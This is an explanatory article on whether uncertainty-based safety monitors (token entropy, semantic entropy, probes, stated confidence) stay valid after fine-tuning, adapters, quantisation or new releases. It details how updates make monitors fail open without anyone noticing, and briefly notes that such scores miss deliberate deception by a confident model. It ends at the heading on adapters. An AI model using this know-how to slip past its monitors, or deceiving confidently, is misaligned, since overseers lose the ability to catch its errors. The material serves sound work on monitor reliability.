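# Do uncertainty-based safety monitors stay valid after a model is fine-tuned or updated?

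## What is an uncertainty-based monitor, and what does it mean for one to be valid?

An uncertainty-based monitor is a safety check that scores how unsure a language model seems about an answer. If the score crosses a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, withholds the answer or calls a human. Developers use these monitors mostly to catch hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. They choose the threshold using scores from one version of the model. When someone later fine-tunes, compresses or replaces that model, the scores can change while the threshold stays the same.

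Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer staff questions about drugs, and a nurse asks it for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this question as an example of a model answering G12C on one run and G12D on another, given identical instructions. Before replying, the assistant drafts ten answers that the nurse doesn't see, of which six are G12C and four are G12D. The monitor converts that disagreement into a number and, because the number is above the threshold, sends the question to a pharmacist. If all ten drafts had agreed, the nurse would have got the answer straight away.

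*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends this kind of check as a safety gate for clinical work, partly because it needs no retraining and works across different models. The method does have these advantages, but its threshold may not carry over to another model, because somebody has to pick it using one particular model's scores.

### Five ways to score doubt

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, define it at step t as

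h(t) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v,

and a monitor usually averages it over the answer. Say the sotorasib answer has ten tokens, and at the decisive one the model gives "C" a probability of 0.6 and "D" 0.4 (invented figures, like those in the next few examples). The entropy there is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two candidates. If each of the other nine tokens has a favourite at 0.99 and one rival at 0.01, each has an entropy of 0.056, and the average over the answer drops to 0.12. The one token that matters nearly vanishes in the mean. Villani and colleagues therefore combine the mean with the maximum, which other tokens cannot dilute.

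Mean log-probability looks only at the tokens the model actually wrote:

(1/N) Σ ln P(token i | question and earlier tokens).

For the answer ending in "C" this is (9 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.6) / 10 = −0.06, where zero would be complete certainty. Dividing by N keeps a long answer from looking less certain than a short one just because its probability is a product of more terms. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this correction has some empirical success but little theory behind it.

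Both scores share a flaw. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings of tokens, so a model that wavers only over the wording can look as unsure as one that wavers over the city. Semantic entropy is meant to fix this. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and take the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the meaning groups c.

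A second language model puts two answers in the same group if it judges that each implies the other. P(c) is the total probability of the answers in the group after rescaling. A simpler version, which works about as well, uses the group's share of the samples instead. With ten answers, a six-to-four split gives an entropy of 0.67, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and ten matching answers give zero. The grouping can fail. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave only the year a television service launched and others gave the full date, and the method counted that as disagreement.

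Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect. The operator asks the model for a probability p that its answer is right and uses 1 − p as the doubt score, so a model that reports 90% gets a score of 0.10. These scores are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence reports from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, against 61.1% for models that reason before they answer. As a result, a small change in the threshold can reclassify no answers or a large block of them.

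Semantic entropy probes try to get the benefit of ten samples for the price of one. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, generated one answer per question and stored the activations h from one layer at one token. They then sampled ten more answers, computed their semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. On these pairs they fitted a logistic regression,

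P(high semantic entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

with weights w and an offset b. If w·h + b comes to 1.5 for a new answer, the probe's output is 0.82. To check that the probes tracked uncertainty, the researchers gave a Llama 2 model background passages containing the answers. Its accuracy went from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's output fell along with it. The probes still detected wrong answers less well than full sampling did.

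What an operator can use depends on what the model's provider exposes.

| Signal | What the operator needs from the model | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of several candidate tokens at each step | 1 |
| Mean log-probability | Probability of each token written | 1 |
| Semantic entropy (counting version) | Text only, plus a second model to compare meanings | 5 to 10 |
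| Stated confidence | Text only | 1 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Internal activations | 1, or none if it uses the question alone |

The literature labels this access inconsistently. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call any use of token probabilities "white-box" access, while Villani and colleagues call it "black-box". An interface may also return fewer candidate tokens than requested. When Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested five candidates per step from GPT-5.4, the interface returned one. The entropy of a single candidate is always zero, so a token-entropy monitor on that interface would never raise an alarm.

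### What the scores catch and what they miss

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that another random seed would have produced a different answer. A model that learned a false belief from its training data instead repeats the same error ten times out of ten, so the semantic entropy is zero.

This was common when Pawar and colleagues tested four models on seven sets of questions. Among the questions answered wrongly, the share with all samples in one meaning group ranged from 39%, on ambiguous trivia, to 99%, on summaries of synthetic financial texts full of similar names and figures. Token probabilities helped distinguish some of these errors. On six of the seven sets, the typical wrong answer in a single group had higher token-level uncertainty than the typical right one. But depending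 on the set, 21% to 56% of those wrong answers had lower token-level uncertainty than the median right answer, so no sensible threshold would catch them.

This problem may be worse in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent when fifteen sampled answers all mean the same as the model's default answer. They counted such errors in Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. If that pattern carries over to newer models, semantic entropy can detect a shrinking share of all errors.

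High uncertainty can also mislead. A model asked how many jurors sit in a criminal trial may reasonably answer 6, 7, 12 or 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

None of these scores measures intent. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, lists "deliberate" deception among the things semantic entropy won't catch. A model can put nearly all the probability on each token of a deceptive answer, or of correct instructions for something dangerous. Low uncertainty means the model would probably give the same answer again, which is no evidence that the answer is harmless.

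### Three meanings of "valid"

Calling a monitor valid can mean that it ranks cases well, that its probabilities are right, or that it achieves the error rates its operators were promised. A monitor can have any one of these properties without the others.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every wrong answer scores above every right one. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy that doesn't account for meaning.

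That number depends on the models and questions tested. On GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues measured 0.48 to 0.62 for standard semantic entropy, which is close to guessing on several of their seven question sets. Part of the drop may come from how they grouped answers, which was by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) rather than by mutual implication. A variant that kept degrees of similarity reached 0.77 on one set. The number also depends on the mix of errors. Tan and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that vary between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low figures follow almost from the definition, since the researchers picked those errors for having samples that all agree, but they show that a single average can hide a large difference between the two kinds of error.

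Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the answers a model calls 80% likely to be right, about 80% should be right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the forecasts into bands, takes the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |mean forecast in band b − observed frequency in band b|.

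In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then had it try. An audit left 87 usable problems, and the model solved nine of them, or about 10%.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Mean forecast | Share solved | Gap |
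|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.513, which is very poor. The AUROC, here the chance that a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one, was 0.714, so the forecasts were still somewhat useful for deciding what to try first. However, nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely. Dividing every forecast by six would lower the average to the observed 10% without changing the ranking.

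ECE also depends on where the bands fall. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. This is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On their four-option questions, guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's older 2.5-generation models, so a newer release is not necessarily better calibrated.

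The people around a monitor experience its operating point, which consists of its detection rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use. The detection rate is the share of cases deserving an alarm that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose the hospital assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the monitor flags 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones. The detection rate is 60% and the false-positive rate is 5%. The pharmacist receives 105 questions, and 40 wrong answers reach the nurses.

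AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, show how much this can matter. Their system answers when a risk score r(x) is at most τ and abstains otherwise. They used labelled questions to choose the largest τ that kept the error rate among answered questions within a target. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, when the target was strict, thresholds on entropy scores let the error rate on new questions stay well above it. The model had not been updated; the scores were poor at separating right from wrong among the most confident answers. The study covers short answers from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may fail differently.

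Guaranteeing an error rate among answered questions is slightly different from guaranteeing an operating point, because the error rate also depends on how often the model errs. In the hospital example, the error rate among answered questions is 40 out of 895, or 4.5%. If the next model made 200 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 100, that rate would rise to 9.5%, even with the same detection and false-positive rates.

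For a monitor that calls a human at a fixed threshold, the most important kind of validity is that the operating point, meaning the detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold, stays the same. It is also the easiest kind to lose, since an update that lowered every score by the same amount would not change the AUROC but would stop many of the alarms.

### What counts as an update

An update is any change to the model under the monitor. A frozen monitor is one whose score, weights and threshold nobody touches while the model changes. Updates come in several common kinds:

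- Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example inputs paired with the desired answers.
- An adapter, most often of the type called LoRA, adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed.
- Preference training uses comparisons between answers to make the preferred kind more likely, either through a separate reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO).
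- Reinforcement learning lets the model generate answers and strengthens whatever earns a reward, such as code that passes its tests.
- Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another.
- Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, to save memory and time.
- A new release replaces the whole model, and it may involve any of the other changes without the customer learning which.

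## How can an update break a monitor without anyone noticing?

A monitor can lose much of its value after an update while still appearing to work, because an update rarely makes it crash. The new model still produces probabilities, the monitor still converts them into scores, and some answers still cross the threshold. The operator can count the alarms but can't see the wrong answers that didn't raise one.

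A simple model of the scores shows how. Suppose harmless cases have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cases that deserve an alarm have mean 2.5 and the same deviation. For the hospital assistant, these are its right and wrong answers. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and put the threshold at 2.326. Then

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.326) = 1%

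detection rate = 1 − Φ(2.326 − 2.5) = 57%

AUROC = Φ(2.5/√2) = 0.96.

If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the monitor flags 57 of them along with 9 right ones.

Normal curves can describe real scores fairly well. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) fitted them to a hallucination detector's scores on school science questions, and the curves implied an AUROC of 0.691, against 0.693 measured. But the means for right and wrong answers were only about 0.7 standard deviations apart. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector that weak would catch about 5% of the wrong answers, so the example here is generous. Normal curves fit the counting version of semantic entropy badly, because ten samples allow at most 42 different values and many questions score exactly zero.

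### The scores move

If an update then lowers every score by 0.5, the false-positive rate falls to 0.24% and the detection rate to 37%. The AUROC stays at 0.96 because an equal shift doesn't change the order of the scores. Per 1,000 answers, the monitor raises 39 alarms instead of 66, and 63 wrong answers reach the nurses instead of 43. The operator could easily mistake the drop in alarms for a sign of a more accurate model, because an intact monitor would also raise 39 alarms if the model made about half as many errors.

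A monitor *fails open* when an update leaves it raising too few alarms, and *fails closed* when it raises too many. If the update had raised every score by 0.5, the monitor would have failed closed, with a false-positive rate of 3.4% and a detection rate of 75%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies probes that flag harmful prompts. It says a probe fails closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles and fails open if the rate falls to half or less. It reports real updates that caused each kind of failure. Failing closed is probably easier to notice, because the pharmacist would get about 30 needless questions instead of 9. A nurse who receives an unflagged wrong answer has no particular reason to report it.

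Scores can also spread out or bunch up. If an update multiplies every score by 1.3, the false-positive rate rises to 3.7%; if it multiplies them by 0.8, the rate falls to 0.18% and detection to 34%. The AUROC again doesn't change. In general, when the harmless scores end up with mean μ and deviation σ,

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((2.326 − μ)/σ).

Shire and Kim checked how much of the damage from real updates these two quantities explain. They took the scores of benign prompts from before an update, shifted and stretched them to match the mean and deviation measured afterwards, and compared the resulting change in the false-positive rate with the actual change. Across 63 combinations of update and model layer, the two agreed within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of cases, compared with 73% for a shift alone. Agreement was easy in most cases because the false-positive rate had barely moved.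 Among the 22 cases where it had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, shifting and stretching explained 17, while shifting alone explained 9. Changes in spread therefore matter in practice, though the other five cases need some further explanation.

Strict thresholds are more fragile. With a threshold at 1.645, which gives a 5% false-positive rate, the same drop of 0.5 leaves the monitor with about a third of its false positives. At the 1% threshold it leaves about a quarter, and at the 0.1% threshold about a sixth, because the tail of a normal curve thins out faster farther from the mean. Operators who want few false alarms use these stricter thresholds.

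### The model grows sharper

An update can lower entropy without changing any answers. For a question with two possible answers, the model gives each a raw score, called a logit. If the gap between the logits is g, the higher-scoring answer has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Suppose fine-tuning doubles every gap, then doubles it again.

| Logit gap | Probability of the favourite | Entropy | Chance that ten samples all agree |
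|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 83% |

A monitor that flags entropy above 0.5 flags this question before the first doubling but not after it. That threshold corresponds to a top answer with a probability of 80%. Once the gaps have doubled, the monitor no longer flags questions where the old model gave its top answer a probability between 67% and 80%. Semantic entropy also falls, because the samples agree more often.

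When each question has two options, rescaling the logits doesn't change how questions rank by the gap between those options. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested this on saved logits from Gemma-31B and Qwen2.5-72B, which had answered yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Rescaling changed none of the answers and barely changed AUROC, but flattening Gemma's probabilities improved its calibration.

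With real vocabularies of many thousands of tokens, the ranking by entropy can change as well. Suppose one token has two candidates at 50% each, and another has one candidate at 70% and ten at 3% each. Their entropies are 0.69 and 1.30. Doubling all the logits leaves the first at 0.69 but lowers the second to 0.13, well below the first, because its ten weaker candidates fall to about 0.2% each.

Lower entropy after an update may be justified. If the updated model gives its top answer 88% probability and is right on 88% of such questions, the monitor is correct to raise fewer alarms. If the model is still right only 73% of the time, the monitor has failed open. The entropy is 0.37 in both cases, so someone has to check the answers to tell them apart. Some evidence suggests that unjustified drops in entropy are common. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning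 raised average log-probabilities on most outputs, whether or not the outputs improved. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and that calibration was worse where probability was more concentrated.

### The signal disappears

Moving the threshold can undo a uniform shift in scores. If every score fell by 0.5, lowering the threshold by the same amount, to 1.826, would restore both the 1% false-positive rate and the 57% detection rate. No threshold can restore both rates if wrong answers no longer score differently from right ones.

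Suppose the update leaves the scores of right answers alone but lowers the mean for wrong answers from 2.5 to 1. The detection rate drops from 57% to 9%, and the AUROC drops to 0.76. The false-positive rate is still 1%, so a check that looked only at right answers would miss the change, and by Shire and Kim's definition the monitor has failed neither open nor closed. The operator could restore the 57% detection rate by lowering the threshold to 0.826, but the false-positive rate would then be 20%. If the mean for wrong answers fell to 0, any threshold would flag the same share of right and wrong answers.

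Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared a shift with a weakened signal on artificial scores. A pure shift did not change the AUROC, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Weakening the signal relative to the noise changed the AUROC by up to 0.13. Refitting the threshold worked well only for the shift, recovering 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal. Because Varshney built these scores by hand, the results don't show how often either failure happens.

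Semantic entropy can lose its signal completely. If all ten samples have the same meaning, the score is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.500 on such questions, and preference training can make them more common. Recalibration can't help, because two answers with the same score will still get the same new score or decision. Even when only some questions are affected, this limits how many errors the monitor can catch. If half of the wrong answers come with ten matching samples, no threshold above zero can catch more than half of the errors.

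### The target moves

An operator needs labeled cases to check whether a monitor still works. How long those labels stay valid depends on what they describe.

A request for help making a weapon is harmful whichever model receives it. A team with a monitor for harmful prompts can therefore keep its labelled prompts, run them through the updated model and measure the new false-positive and detection rates straight away. (If the monitor judges the model's replies instead, someone has to label the new replies.)

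An error label describes one answer by one model. Suppose the old assistant told the nurse that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, and a pharmacist marked this as wrong. If the new assistant correctly says G12C, the stored label is out of date, and an alarm on that question, which used to be correct, is now a false positive. An update can also make a correct answer wrong, which puts its label out of date too.

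This reshuffling can be extensive even after a small update. *Confident in a Confidence Score* regraded a model's outputs after every pass through the fine-tuning data and compared the answers to every pair of test questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, the quality ranking of the two answers changed in about 49% of pairs from one pass to the next, and the confidence ranking changed in about 46%. For BART, a much smaller and older model, the quality ranking changed in only 4% of pairs on maths problems. Reusing old grades might therefore badly mislead a team monitoring the Llama model, even if it caused few problems with BART.

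Regrading can take little work if each question has a stored reference answer, because a program can often compare the new output with it. Grading open-ended clinical advice usually requires a person, or a second model whose own errors someone has to estimate.

The number of errors matters too, even if the detection and false-positive rates hold. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong. The share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

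precision = e × detection rate / (e × detection rate + (1 − e) × false-positive rate).

When 10% of answers are wrong, a monitor with a 57% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate has 86% precision. If a better model gets only 2% wrong, precision drops to 54%, so nearly half of the pharmacist's alarms are false, even though the monitor's detection and false-positive rates haven't changed. To restore 86% precision, an operator would have to raise the threshold to about 3.14, which would reduce detection to 26%.

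*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured this effect in financial data, where official calendars showed which detections were real. The detector scanned share-index futures for price jumps caused by economic announcements. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, every detection was real. On first Fridays, 82% of which had an announcement, precision was 91%. On a set of business days, about 10% of which had an announcement, it was 18.3%. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the business days, whereas the formula gave 17.7%.

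A better model may also make different errors. If a larger share of its remaining errors are self-consistent, as Tan and colleagues found in larger models, the update both lowers the error rate and makes semantic entropy worse at detecting errors.

### What nobody can know without new grading

Deployers without fresh grades still have the scores of the new model's answers. A natural repair is to move the threshold until the monitor flags the same share of answers as before, which always works in the narrow sense that the number of alarms returns to normal. However,

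share flagged = e × detection rate + (1 − e) × false-positive rate,

and the deployer observes only the left-hand side. Many combinations on the right give the same total. In the table below, each row describes a different update, after which the deployer has reset the threshold to flag 66 of every 1,000 answers, as before. In the two rows where the error rate changes, right and wrong answers each keep their old score distributions.

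| What the update did | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered every score by 0.5 | 100 | 57 | 9 | 57% | 1.0% |
| Cut the error rate to 2% | 20 | 16 | 50 | 81% | 5.1% |
| Raised the error rate to 20% | 200 | 65 | 1 | 32% | 0.15% |
| Erased the signal | 100 | 7 | 59 | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The repair works perfectly in the first row. In the third, 135 wrong answers per 1,000 get through, up from 43, while the pharmacist's workload doesn't change. The scores as a whole would look different in some of these cases, which could make a careful deployer suspicious, but the deployer still wouldn't know the missing rates.

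Shire and Kim got a similar result with harmful prompts when they reset thresholds using unlabelled traffic. They kept the flagged share constant while the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%. On the seven updates tested with one dataset, the probes caught 21% to 23% of harmful prompts, compared with 37% to 42% before the update, and the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target.

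More unlabelled data would not solve this. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for classifiers that return several possible labels. It constructs two situations with identical labelled data from the old setting and identical unlabelled data from the new one, but with different correct thresholds. No method can tell the two apart without new labels. For example, an updated assistant might give a batch of answers about a new drug that all get middling scores from the monitor. Flagging them adds false positives if they are all right and detections if they are all wrong, but the scores are the same in both cases.

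The proof allows the relation between inputs and labels to change without limit, but under narrower assumptions, guarantees are possible without new labels. If an update changed only how many answers are wrong, and not the score distributions of right and wrong answers, the old threshold would keep its false-positive rate. Resetting the threshold to restore the number of alarms would then damage the monitor, as in the table's second and third rows. But a deployer would need some reason to believe that the score distributions had stayed the same, since fine-tuning changes the probabilities from which the monitor computes its scores.

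## What do supervised fine-tuning, adapters and quantisation do to entropy and confidence scores?

Supervised fine-tuning usually makes a model look more certain, whether or not its answers get better. Adapters have raised entropy in some models and lowered it in others, even with the same training recipe. Four-bit quantisation can leave a model about as confident as before but less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from small and medium-sized models, and each pattern has exceptions.

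### Twelve scores, before and after fine-tuning

In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026), Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung fine-tuned six models, ranging from BART to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, reading comprehension and school maths. They compared twelve scores before and after fine-tuning for each model and task, for a total of 216 combinations.

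The twelve scores include mean log-probability and token entropy, but not semantic entropy. Three others use beam search, which tracks several likely answers as the model writes, and compare or combine the probabilities of those answers. The rest involve dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that repeated runs differ, or multiply a probability score by a consistency score.

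The researchers graded each score by its prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. They discarded answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracked the average quality of those that remained. If A is the area under that curve,

PRR = (A(score) − A(random order)) / (A(perfect order) − A(random order)).

A PRR of 1 means that discarding the least confident answers first removes the worst answers first, and a PRR of 0 means that it does no better than discarding at random. Suppose four answers, ordered from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong and right. As they are discarded one at a time in that order, the average quality of the remaining answers starts at 0.50 and then becomes 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, for a mean of 0.667. A perfect order would average 0.792 and a random one 0.5, so the PRR is (0.667 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57. The paper calls this calibration, but PRR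 measures ranking because it depends only on the order of the answers.

The paper reports that PRR got worse in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly). It concludes that nobody can predict from the original model whether PRR will improve or worsen.

That conclusion depends on whether a higher score means more or less confidence. Log-probability rises with confidence, while entropy falls. Putting entropy into the PRR formula without reversing it discards the most certain answers first, so a useful score gets a negative PRR (it would be −0.57 in the four-answer example). The published results follow this pattern. For BART on reading comprehension, the PRR of log-probability changed by +0.626 and that of token entropy by −0.638. The appendix of *Confident in a Confidence Score* lists entropy among the scores where higher means less confident, and gives this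 as the reason for the mirrored values. Yet the count of 112 includes every negative change as a deterioration. Higher values mean less confidence for seven of the twelve scores, and the main results don't reverse them, so the same method would have found 126 deteriorations even if fine-tuning had improved every score in every setting.

Reversing those seven scores gives a very different count. (It is approximate, because reversing the order of the answers doesn't exactly flip the sign of a PRR.)

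| Task | Worse, as published | Worse, with seven scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 40 of 72 | 12 of 72 |
| Reading comprehension | 41 of 72 | 1 of 72 |
| Maths | 31 of 72 | 53 of 72 |
| All | 112 of 216 | 66 of 216 |

Most of the remaining deteriorations are in maths, and many of them probably aren't real either. Before fine-tuning, all twelve maths scores for the two largest models had a PRR of exactly 0.5, ignoring the sign, with no variation across three runs. The most likely explanation is that the untuned models got no answers right by the paper's exact-match test, which would leave nothing to rank and make 0.5 a placeholder. After tuning, Qwen's scores were between 0.56 and 0.73, so they count as improvements. BART's all fell by about 0.47, which would fit a drop from the same placeholder to nearly zero.

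On the other two tasks, ranking improved in 131 of 144 combinations, but the paper warns that the untuned models were producing general text rather than attempting the task. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence for an operator with a working monitor, whose model already does its job before tuning. For Gemma 2 9B, whose scores ranked its translations fairly well before tuning, ranking got worse on all twelve scores, and the PRR for token entropy fell from about 0.7 to just over 0.6.

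A fairer comparison starts after the first epoch, or pass through the training data, when the model has begun to learn the task. Between then and the end of training, only two of the 216 changes were statistically significant. All twelve scores still got worse for Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension. The biggest fall, of 0.33, was in the beam-search ratio, which compares the probability of the best beam-search answer with that of a lower-ranked one. The paper also reports falls of up to 0.29 between consecutive epochs. Some of those are in scores with a reversed scale, where a fall isn't a decline, but the beam-search ratio did lose 0.28 in one epoch when Qwen was learning to translate.

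Some of the study's results hold regardless of the direction of the scores. Ninety of the 216 changes were significant increases or decreases. When the researchers fixed training at 2,500 steps and varied only the number of examples, from 100 to 2,000, PRR differed significantly in 13 combinations. So a second round of tuning with the same recipe but a different amount of data can change how well the monitor performs.

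The test closest to actual monitoring used the scores to pick out right answers to questions about common misconceptions. The paper reports that AUROC fell after fine-tuning in 35 of 72 cases, or about 32 if scores that tended to rank wrong answers above right ones are reversed. The losses varied by model, with eleven of Qwen's twelve scores getting worse but only one of Gemma 2 9B's. For log-probability, AUROC fell from 0.687 to 0.553 in Qwen and rose from 0.399 to 0.517 in Gemma. Some of these changes may be noise, because most of the figures are close to 0.5 (chance) and the test set was a fraction of 817 questions.

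The claim that the direction is unpredictable is therefore only partly true. For a given model and task, the twelve scores mostly improve or deteriorate together, so replacing token entropy with another of them would probably not protect an operator. It is still hard to predict for which models and tasks the scores will deteriorate.

### Why confidence can rise on a wrong answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to put more probability on the wording of one reference answer. Text that resembles the training answers also gains probability, even when it is wrong. In an example from *Confident in a Confidence Score*, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never strikes twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.70.

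From one epoch to the next, log-probability rose on 51% to 68% of test answers, depending on the model and task. For BART on reading comprehension, it rose on 55% of answers, but only about a sixth of those answers had improved. Between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident in a worse answer on 51% of the reading questions and less confident in a better answer on 12%. Flan-T5, another small model, showed the opposite pattern on translation, becoming more confident in a worse answer in 2% of cases and less confident in a better answer in 80%.

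The paper also reports that consistency scores tend to become underconfident instead. But its example is the variance between dropout runs, which falls as the runs produce more similar outputs. If the researchers did not reverse that score either, some of the apparent underconfidence is just a better model producing more consistent outputs.

To see whether familiarity drives the rise in confidence, the researchers compared each test item's log-probability with its similarity to the nearest training example. For BART the association, again expressed as a PRR, was 0.12 to 0.32 in maths and 0.10 to 0.21 in reading comprehension. In translation it was close to zero for BART and negative for Flan-T5. Familiarity can therefore explain at most part of the problem.

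The effect of fine-tuning on confidence also seems to depend on what the model already knows. Wang, Shi and colleagues found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that training data consistent with a model's existing knowledge made it overconfident, while new knowledge improved its calibration. If the hospital fine-tunes its assistant on a pharmacy handbook that the assistant mostly knows, training could easily keep raising its confidence after its accuracy has stopped improving.

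*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that supervised fine-tuning produces well-calibrated confidence. The argument rests on the training loss. Suppose 70% of a group of similar training cases have the label A, and the model gives A a probability p. Its average loss is

−(0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)),

which is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model should learn the true frequency. But a model that can memorise individual cases can push its probability for each one close to 1, while new cases still turn out to be A only 70% of the time. That would be one way to reconcile the theory with the overconfidence that Wang and colleagues found.

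The two lines of work also use different signals. *Know When You're Wrong* uses the probability of a classification label, or of a yes or no when the model checks its own answer. The scores in *Confident in a Confidence Score* mostly cover whole generated answers, so they also depend on wording. A monitor that uses the probability of a single label may therefore be more likely to stay valid after fine-tuning than one that averages over free text.

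### Less entropy per token, but sometimes more per answer

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base models with fine-tuned ones on sentence completion, maths, coding and story writing. Uncertainty per token generally fell, by amounts that depended heavily on the task. They also defined a measure for the whole answer, canopy entropy, which adds up the entropy at every step and averages the total over prompts and possible answers. They proved that it equals

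H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X),

where X is the prompt, N the length of the answer and Y its text. The first term is the uncertainty about how long the answer will be, and the second is the uncertainty about its content once the length is known.

The per-token and whole-answer measures can move in opposite directions, because fine-tuned models tend to write more. Suppose a base model writes 50 tokens with an average entropy of 0.8, and its fine-tuned version writes 200 tokens with an average of 0.3. The average falls by more than half, but the total rises from 40 to 60. A monitor could then flag too few answers if it uses the average, or too many if it uses the total.

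Fine-tuning can also change which answers a monitor flags. In base models, longer answers often had lower entropy per token. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly shifted this correlation in the positive direction. A threshold on average entropy would then flag more long answers, relative to short ones, than before. Fine-tuning may also help monitoring by making token entropy a better stand-in for semantic entropy. With length and other factors held constant, the correlation between per-token entropy and the variety of meanings in a model's answers nearly tripled.

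*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examined whether a model's entropy matches its loss on human text. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses, reduced the mismatch in other model families but seemed to increase it in Llama 3. The researchers suspected that Llama 3's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was misconfigured. A deployer could make a similar mistake when installing an update, and its effect would be hard to distinguish from a real change in the model.

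### Adapters can move entropy either way

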